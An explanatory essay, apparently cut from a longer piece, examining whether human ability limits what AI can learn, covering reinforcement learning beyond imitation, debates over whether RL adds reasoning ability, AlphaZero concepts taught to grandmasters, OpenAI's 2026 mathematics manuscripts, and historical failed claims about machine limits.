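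These results refute the ceiling claim only if "human" means any one of the teachers, rather than all of them working together. The 101 players could have held a vote themselves, and the two people who knew about Ana could have talked to each other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise write that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model could find solutions no human expert could devise.

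### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, but not a teacher who can do the task. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used the network to look several moves ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

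After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on games between human experts. That network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. The imitation argument predicts that weaker play, but AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence that the argument applies only to imitation.

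David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to use this approach far beyond games. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI systems will soon use up most of the high-quality data people can provide, and that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

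A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms by fixed rules. It can check a proof that no person could have found, but not whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. An AI may therefore prove a statement that turns out to be trivial because someone wrote it down wrongly.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. New theorems go beyond what people have proved so far, though people might still be able to prove them without AI.

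Test scores in mathematics have also risen quickly. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 research-level problems. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), has 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

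The early and late scores are not strictly comparable because problems were corrected in between, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. FrontierMath's problems come from many branches of mathematics, and few mathematicians, if any, could solve all of them alone. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so the results don't show that AI has passed humanity as a whole.

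Robots are still well below human level at much easier tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, failed to load a washing machine in simulation. A missing verifier doesn't explain this failure, because it is easy to check whether laundry is in the machine. To learn a task, a system also has to be able to make enough attempts, and some of them have to succeed.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

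Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts with a *base model* that has already learned from text. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program verifies them. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem is

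1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 1% of the time will therefore solve the problem within 256 attempts about 92% of the time.

The models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. One base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version with reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because the researchers read some of the base models' answers to the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning.

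Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0% of the time, so its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

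A common training method also learns nothing from problems that the model always gets wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why. The method scores each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same problem:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average, and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary. If one answer in eight is correct, the correct answer scores about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training can favour the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and there is no answer to favour. (In practice, developers add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero in such cases.) A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

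Later work on small models mostly supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models with the models they had started from. When the models had little space to answer, most of the change came from whether they finished within the limit. With enough space, they gained mainly by making fewer mistakes on problems that the starting models could sometimes solve. Problems that only the newer models solved added at most 2.1 percentage points to their scores. Yang checked 144 such cases in physics, and only 3.5% held up. However, Yang counted a problem as unsolved by a starting model if that model got it wrong in all eight attempts, and all 20 starting models had already been trained in long reasoning.

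Much of a trained model's improvement over its base model can also depend on a small number of words. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write answers to competition problems, but replaced its next word or word fragment whenever the trained model preferred a different one. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. The trained model often writes "Wait" when it checks its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points made its performance worse. The researchers say their findings don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning.

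Others argue that it does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) holds that a model can learn to do single steps more reliably and then join them into solutions the base model did not have. Suppose a problem needs 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% a step, the model will solve the problem about 21% of the time. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but if having a capability means succeeding at a stated rate, the trained model has gained a new one.

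Part of the dispute is therefore a matter of definition, because whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text, so with enough attempts a base model would write a correct proof of any theorem that has one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number.

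Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate on some new combinations of skills rose from almost zero to 60–70%, but it still failed when a problem needed a completely different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models usually couldn't combine two mathematical skills they had learned. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve longer chains of problems, but only if its earlier training had included some short chains.

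One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on problems a model can almost solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but not out of reach. Cai and colleagues used this idea to help with problems the models always failed. In each round, they showed the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than their base models did. But a teacher wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show that a model could make the same progress alone.

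AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty by playing against itself. Every game had a winner, so even two terrible players produced a result to learn from, and the opponent improved at the same rate as the learner. A model that always fails at a hard mathematics problem has no success to learn from and no opponent at its own level. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore looks practical, and they suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment could overcome it.

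Even if reinforcement learning never added anything to a base model, it would not follow that human ability is the limit of what AI can learn. Yue and colleagues compared models with other models, and a base model that has learned from millions of people may already be able to do things that no single person can.

### Tasks that only people can grade

No program can reliably judge whether an essay is wise or whether advice is kind. For such tasks, developers often ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its predictions as the training score. If the raters can't tell a sound legal argument from one that only sounds convincing, both get the same score, and training doesn't favor the sound one. If the weaker argument is worded more confidently and the raters like confidence, training will favor it.

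Silver and Sutton think that having people rate a system's actions before seeing the results limits what it can learn, because the system can't discover a better strategy that the raters don't recognise as better. They would rather score the results. Someone who reads a cake recipe may reject an unusual ingredient, but would change their mind after tasting the cake. A person still gives the score, but no longer has to predict whether the recipe will work.

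Human grading also doesn't limit a machine to what people can produce. Most people can recognise a good joke more easily than they can write one, so a comedian who learned only from audiences could become funnier than anyone in them, and a machine could do the same. The limit is then what people can recognise, which depends on how much time and help they have. For example, a rater who has a week and a law library to check a legal brief will catch mistakes they would miss in five minutes.

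For some tasks, human judgement defines success rather than just measuring it. If a song succeeds when listeners enjoy it, no verifier is better than the listeners. A machine could still write songs that people enjoy more than any song written by a human.

### How fast a machine can learn

A learner is also limited by the information it has. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that three frames don't contain enough information for that. This is another case of what Brcic and Yampolskiy call indistinguishability, which no amount of intelligence can overcome without more data.

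A similar limit applies to experiments. An experiment with two possible results can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of a set of equally likely explanations. Twenty such experiments can therefore single out one explanation from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576), but not reliably from a billion. This limit is principled and applies equally to people and machines. A learner that already knows a lot can start with fewer possible explanations.

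The essay also argues that training is slow because later ideas build on earlier ones, so working out what the data imply takes time. It doesn't estimate how slow, and it still predicts that superintelligence will be possible. A limit on the speed of learning doesn't necessarily limit how much a machine can eventually learn.

Experiments can take much longer than the thinking behind them. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, and adding more laboratories won't shorten it. Suppose a research project requires two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for experiments, each of which depends on the one before. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would reduce the total from ten years to eight. It could save more time only by making some experiments shorter or unnecessary, for example by choosing more informative ones or replacing them with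 accurate simulations.

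## Whether a machine could know what no human could understand

A machine that outperforms its human teachers may still know nothing that people couldn't work out for themselves, given enough time. One argument seems to settle this in favour of the ceiling claim. A computer runs its program one small operation at a time, and a patient person could carry out the same operations on paper, writing down the contents of the computer's memory and changing them as each instruction requires. The person would eventually reach the same answer, so, on this argument, no machine could compute anything that a human couldn't.

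### A pencil, paper and unlimited time

Someone who took ten seconds to do each operation by hand would need about 317,000 years without sleep to run a program of 10^12 operations. A language model with 100 billion settings uses roughly two operations per setting for each word or word fragment it writes, so in that time the person would produce about five words or fragments. The ceiling claim is about learning, so the person would also have to do the training by hand. Training a large model can take 10^25 operations, which at the same pace would last more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

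The argument therefore works only if "in principle" ignores the length of a human life. Other idealisations give very different results, again at ten seconds a step:

| Who does the work | Steps they could complete |
|---|---|
| One adult in 60 years of waking hours | About 130 million |
| Everyone alive today in a century of waking hours | About 1.7 × 10^18 |
| One person with unlimited time and paper | Any finite number |

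If all 8 billion people shared the 10^12 operations equally, they would finish in about 21 minutes, provided no step had to wait for another. But a single modern AI chip, at about 10^15 operations a second, could do a century of all humanity's work in half an hour.

The idealisation also has to apply to both people and machines. With unlimited time and memory, a machine could compute anything a person can compute by following a procedure, and a person could carry out any machine's program. Both could then compute the same things, and the claim that human ability is a ceiling would be true but uninteresting.

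Even with unlimited time, the argument doesn't cover tasks with a deadline, such as steering a falling bicycle.

Carrying out steps is also different from understanding them. The man in Searle's Chinese room follows his rulebook perfectly and learns no Chinese. Someone who ran AlphaZero's chess program on paper would find a brilliant move without knowing why it was good. A practical test of understanding is whether a person can handle new cases without rerunning the whole procedure. The pencil-and-paper argument gives no reason to think people could pass this test for everything a machine might learn.

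### Universal explainers and closed minds

Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any other being could. He compares this to computing, where a universal computer with enough memory and time can do any kind of computation that a later computer can. Deutsch thinks explaining has a similar threshold and that people have crossed it.

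If an AI understood something, its understanding would be a computation. A human with enough extra speed and memory could follow the same thoughts, and people can add both by using notebooks and computers. On this view, an AI might think faster than people or keep more in mind at once, but people could understand any of its ideas. Deutsch adds that believing in a subject we could never understand is like believing in the supernatural, because it treats part of the world as inexplicable.

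The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that property or theory. No monkey, for example, will ever grasp what an electron is. McGinn thought that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People can examine their own experience, but they learn nothing about neurons that way. They can observe the brain with their senses, but they find only more matter in space, and the theories they build from such observations use concepts of the same sort. He concluded that people cannot discover the connection between the brain and consciousness by either method.

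McGinn believed this connection was entirely natural. That weakens Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural, because the reason people couldn't grasp it would be an ordinary fact about how human brains form concepts.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which people have some idea how to investigate, from *mysteries*, which may be permanently out of reach. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argued that humans, as animals, have limits too, because whatever lets a child learn a language from so little evidence must make other things hard or impossible to learn. The no-free-lunch theorems give this some support, since assumptions that help a learner in some worlds hurt it in others.

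Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails. A rat can neither solve the prime-number maze nor understand the question, whereas people can at least ask what consciousness is. Chomsky himself had emphasised that language lets people understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asked why they couldn't understand the sentences that best state the answer.

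This reply works well for consciousness, but less well for questions nobody has thought to ask. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people believe they have general intelligence only because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. A person can also understand every sentence of an explanation without understanding the whole, as can happen when checking a long proof line by line.

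Deutsch, McGinn, Chomsky and Dennett all accept that the brain is finite and physical. Deutsch differs from McGinn and Chomsky in holding that people's ways of forming new concepts are open-ended. Universal computation doesn't settle this. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but one with only a word processor installed will never come up with a theory of gravity. Neither side has proved the premise it needs, which for Deutsch is that people can supply themselves with whatever program they lack, and for his opponents is that there is some concept people couldn't build from the ones they have.

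Students now learn about negative numbers and curved space, which able people once found absurd. Such examples from the history of science seem to favour Deutsch, but they can't rule out ideas beyond human understanding, because they include only ideas that people came to understand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct test. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts in an experiment described in full in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

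The researchers began with positions where AlphaZero's search rated one line of play above others. They looked for a pattern of activity in its neural network that was stronger along the higher-rated line than along the others and involved as little of the network as possible. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and collected other positions in which it guided AlphaZero's play.

Next, they tested whether a machine could learn each concept from examples. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fit patterns in human games at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

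The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words or label for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
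|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moved it further forward, provoking a black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players have long provoked weaknesses, but they wouldn't normally do so to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

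Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It tested only four players, and the later puzzles may have been easier by chance. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. All four got the same kind of lesson, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved with practice alone.

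The results still count against the idea that people can't understand anything a machine discovers for itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also counts against it, reporting that many familiar human chess concepts can be found in AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. But the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. The researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach to another machine, and they rejected candidates for several reasons, including that a weaker program had already learned them. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from examining far more positions than a person can, and a grandmaster couldn't be taught to match that speed.

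### Proofs that nobody has read

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about *Pythagorean triples*, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². The question was whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue without making all three members of any triple the same colour. Such a colouring is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not from 1 to 7,825.

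There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, or about 10^2355, so nobody could try them all. The researchers used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce the problem to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer ruled out in two days. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second without stopping would take about 250,000 years to finish it.

Mathematicians understand the question, the method and the program that checked the result, but they don't know why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. There may be a short explanation that nobody has found, or there may be no reason beyond the individual cases.

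Some theorems have no short proof. Suppose a formula gave, for any statement of arithmetic, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof in a particular formal system. A computer could then check every possible proof up to that length and determine whether the statement was provable. That would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do, so no such formula exists. Whatever formula anyone proposes, even 1,000^n for statements n symbols long, some provable statement will need a longer proof. Many such proofs would be too long even for machines, but others would be short enough for a machine to check and too long for any person to read. Adding new axioms might shorten a particular proof, but other theorems would still exceed any proposed limit.

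The 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 are hard to read for other reasons. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases.

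Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had complete, computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the collection's formal statements meant the same as the original problems.

The written proof can also differ from the one a computer checked. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, but someone who studied the paper would be studying a different proof from the one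 Lean checked.

The results without Lean proofs depend on human readers to find mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

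Many of the manuscripts are also badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. According to Infobae, mathematicians told Scientific American that understanding the whole collection could take months or years.

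That is a reason to expect slow progress, but not to think the proofs are beyond human understanding. Someone could rewrite an obscure paper, and an AI could help to explain it. People have also produced proofs that hardly anyone could read in full. The classification of finite simple groups originally took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. OpenAI's claimed proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is only 1,147 pages long. Mathematicians in general can't judge that proof because OpenAI has shown it only to a committee of five physicists.

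### Four meanings of "beyond humans"

People use "beyond humans" for at least four different things, and only some of them have known examples.

| Meaning | Example | Can people understand it with help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | A trillion operations in a fraction of a second | Yes, but not at that speed |
| Too long | The 200-terabyte proof | They understand the method, but can't read the whole proof |
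| Unlike our senses | Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina | Probably, with the right instruments |
| Not graspable at all | None known | No, by definition |

The retina example comes from a 2018 study that Yampolskiy cites. A neural network learned to estimate people's age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the back of the eye, although eye specialists hadn't known that such photographs revealed a person's sex. His other examples include recovering passwords from the sound of typing. He concludes that humans lack general intelligence because machines already do things no human could learn. But he compares machines with people who have no computers, so his examples refute the ceiling claim for an unaided person but not for humanity with its tools.

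LeCun imagines a surgeon randomly rearranging the million or so nerve fibres from a baby's eye. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see normally, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A computer could probably unscramble the signals by comparing many images to work out which fibres belong together, since neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness. People can understand that method, even if no child's visual system could carry it out.

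The mathematician Richard Hamming observed that dogs can smell things we can't, and suggested that there may likewise be thoughts we can't think. But people can often understand what they can't sense or picture by translating the information into a form they can use. Chemists can use instruments to identify many of the smells we miss, and students can calculate that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners even though people can't picture one.

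To show that a machine knew something people couldn't grasp at all, it would have to succeed reliably at a task while people still failed to understand how, even after every such translation and with whatever time, instruments and teaching they needed. Yampolskiy suggests looking for tasks that would take a person more than 120 years to learn and a computer only seconds. Finding one would be evidence that the task takes too long to learn in one lifetime, but a longer-lived person might still learn it.

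The two chess concepts on which the grandmasters did worse aren't examples either, since each player had only about four puzzles per concept, too few to show that they couldn't learn it. The explanation of consciousness that McGinn thought humans couldn't understand isn't an example, because no machine has found one. The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none exist, because machines have been teaching themselves superhuman skills for only a short time and hardly anyone has yet tried to teach those skills to people.

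## How to tell which kind of limit one is facing

Five tests help to tell principled, practical and priority limits apart, though each can mislead.

### Five tests

The easiest test is to ask which assumptions a claimed limit depends on. Predicting the weather from past records alone was once estimated to take about 10^30 years of data. Current AI models do it with about 40 years, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The estimate assumed that forecasters would find a past day when the atmosphere looked like today's and predict that the same weather would follow. That method needs so much data because close matches for the whole planet are extremely rare. A neural network instead learns how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and it can apply what it learned about storms in one region to another. The test misleads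 when a claim depends on an assumption nobody has noticed. People can also add assumptions after a claim fails, which makes it impossible to disprove.

Another test is to look for a natural system that already does the task. Birds showed that no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight, but not that people could build an aircraft or that one could carry 300 passengers. The lack of a natural example is even weaker evidence of a limit, since people communicate by radio and no animal does.

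One test of a proof that machines can't do something is whether it also applies to humans. If it implies that people can't do something they do every day, it must contain a mistake or a false assumption. Turing's halting proof has stood since 1936, and it would also apply to people if a program could reproduce their answers. The test can mislead, because a correct proof that doesn't apply to people may still apply to only one design of machine.

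It also helps to see whether performance rises with data, money or compute. Robots have improved as companies paid for more data, which suggests that they haven't reached a principled limit. But a rising curve can level off. Suppose a system's error rate is

E = c + a/N^b

where N is the amount of training data and a, b and c are fixed numbers. If c is 0, enough data will make the error as small as anyone likes. If c is 0.02, the error will never fall below 2%. While the error is still around 40%, the two curves look almost the same. Even if c is 0, improvement may be too expensive. When b is 0.1, halving the error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data.

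A rising performance curve can mislead, because a method can keep improving without being able to reach its goal. Dreyfus (1965) joked in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, then climbing a tree is progress towards the Moon. A flat curve can mislead too, because a change of design may succeed where more data can't. For example, a single-layer perceptron can't learn exclusive or from any amount of data, but a network with a hidden layer can.

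The last test is to ask what single change would remove the limit. If someone can name one that breaks no law of nature, the limit is at most practical, though the change may depend on several other inventions or turn out to be impossible. Someone who can't name one may just not have thought of it yet.

### Dreyfus on chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

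Dreyfus thought chess programs had a deeper problem than poor programming. A chess program has to judge whether a piece is in danger. That depends on whether another piece defends it, whether capturing it would allow checkmate, and who has the initiative. But these depend on which pieces are in danger. A program with a crude definition of danger plays badly, and a complete definition is circular. If programmers kept refining their definitions, he wrote, the limits of such programs would become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He thought people avoid this circularity by making their definitions only as precise as the situation requires.

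*The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* examines a game that Dreyfus lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus complained that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess, which is fair, because his argument was about programs that use rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. But he had also written that digital computers could handle games like chess only to a small extent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

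Deep Blue gave positions a rough score, without a complete definition of danger, and looked so far ahead that many of the score's mistakes stopped mattering. Chess programs also look further ahead where captures are still possible, so they do more work on unclear positions, much as Dreyfus said people do.

Looking ahead in chess takes a lot of computation. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play three moves by each side. Programmers knew a method that skips only moves that can't affect the choice, which at best reduces the 1.8 billion final positions to about 86,000. Most of the remaining progress came from faster computers.

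Dreyfus had assumed that programs would keep relying on definitions written by hand and, less obviously, that computers would not get faster. Checking whether performance was rising would not have helped him in 1965, because chess programs had hardly improved in nine years. He thought that playing chess took a kind of awareness that digital computers lacked. He could not have thought that a law of nature forbade it, because people can play chess.

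In the essay *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Daily Papert), the mathematician Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of taking his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could work.

Dreyfus was partly right about what the field needed. He expected major progress to require a different kind of computer, and he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of a machine whose parts have no easily described function. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus also noted that people eventually turned lead into gold, after they gave up on alchemy and learned to change the nucleus.

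### A theorem about one design

In 1969 Papert published a famous impossibility result of his own in *Perceptrons*, a book he wrote with Marvin Minsky. It is about networks in which fixed detectors each respond to part of a picture and a single layer of adjustable weights adds up their outputs. One of its theorems concerns deciding whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd.

1. Suppose the picture has n positions, each black or white, and each detector looks at no more than k of them.
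2. Average the network's total over every possible rearrangement of the positions. The result is a polynomial in m, the number of black dots, and its degree is at most k.
3. To give the right answer, the total must be above the threshold when m is odd and below it when m is even. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n.
4. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed value at most k times, so k must be at least n. At least one detector has to look at the whole picture.

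Exclusive or is the same problem with two positions. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could solve it but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help, though they presented this as an intuition that others should check.

Many readers thought the book's conclusions applied to neural networks in general. Research on them shrank in the 1970s, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how changing each weight in every layer would affect the network's error. So the principled limit applied only to single-layer networks, and the limit on neural networks as a whole was practical.

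If people had asked in 1969 what single change would remove the limit, the answer would have been "another layer." That answer was correct but incomplete, because the extra layer was of little use until people could train it.

### Optimism that failed

In 1965, the year of Dreyfus's paper, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a person can do. They still can't. Dreyfus collected several other forecasts that had already failed or were about to:

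- In 1957 a researcher expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Two years later, a more cautious estimate gave another five.
- In 1960 the author of a geometry program wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.
- Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, after early results had convinced many researchers that a working system was close.

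Machines now read pages, prove theorems and translate. The forecasters who predicted this were right that there was no principled limit, but they were wrong by decades about when the practical limits would be overcome. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on translation, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but that the few remaining ones were much harder. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take.

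### Remembered and forgotten claims

Claims about what machines can't do seem to fail more often than they do, because people remember the failures, such as those about chess, better than the claims that still stand. People rarely mention the correct claim that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose critics made 100 such claims, of which 40 failed and 60 still stand. If people remember 30 of the failures and only 5 of the others, about 86% of the claims they remember will be failures, compared with 40% of all the claims.

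A fairer check starts with a list that someone wrote in advance, such as the one Dreyfus made. He called four kinds of task "totally intractable" for digital computers: riddles, problems that require insight, translation between natural languages, and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. He thought computers could make only limited progress on chess and Go, complex combinatorial problems, proofs in difficult areas of mathematics, and finding complex patterns in noise. Computers now do well at nearly all of these, though "problems that require insight" is too vague to score.

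That is strong evidence against Dreyfus's reasons for placing the limit where he did. It doesn't show how often such claims fail in general, because one critic wrote the whole list and the paper is famous partly because its chess argument turned out so badly. Holson's second set of robot challenges is a better test because its results aren't known yet.

### When scores overstate ability

ARC-AGI-2 is a test made up of abstract puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The best AI system that the test's designers reported in May 2025 had scored 3.0%. In July 2026, a system scored 92.5%. People could already solve these puzzles, so there was little reason to think the limit was principled, and the rise shows that it was not. But the rise on this one test doesn't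 show that reasoning in general improved by nearly as much.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that test scores are weak evidence of general ability. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. When researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what those options were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Some developers also tested many versions of a model privately on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

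SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models fix real faults in software. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In February 2026 the company said it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

The audit found that some tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which makes them look better than they are. About 82 of the 500 problems in the full test are flawed. If all 82 rejected every correct solution, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and a higher score would suggest that it had seen them.

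Landgrebe and Smith also compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which uses some code that was never public. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro is also harder, so memorised answers may explain only part of the difference. They also accept that flawed tests don't support their claim that general AI is impossible, and that models keep improving on tests designed to prevent cheating, though the gains are smaller.

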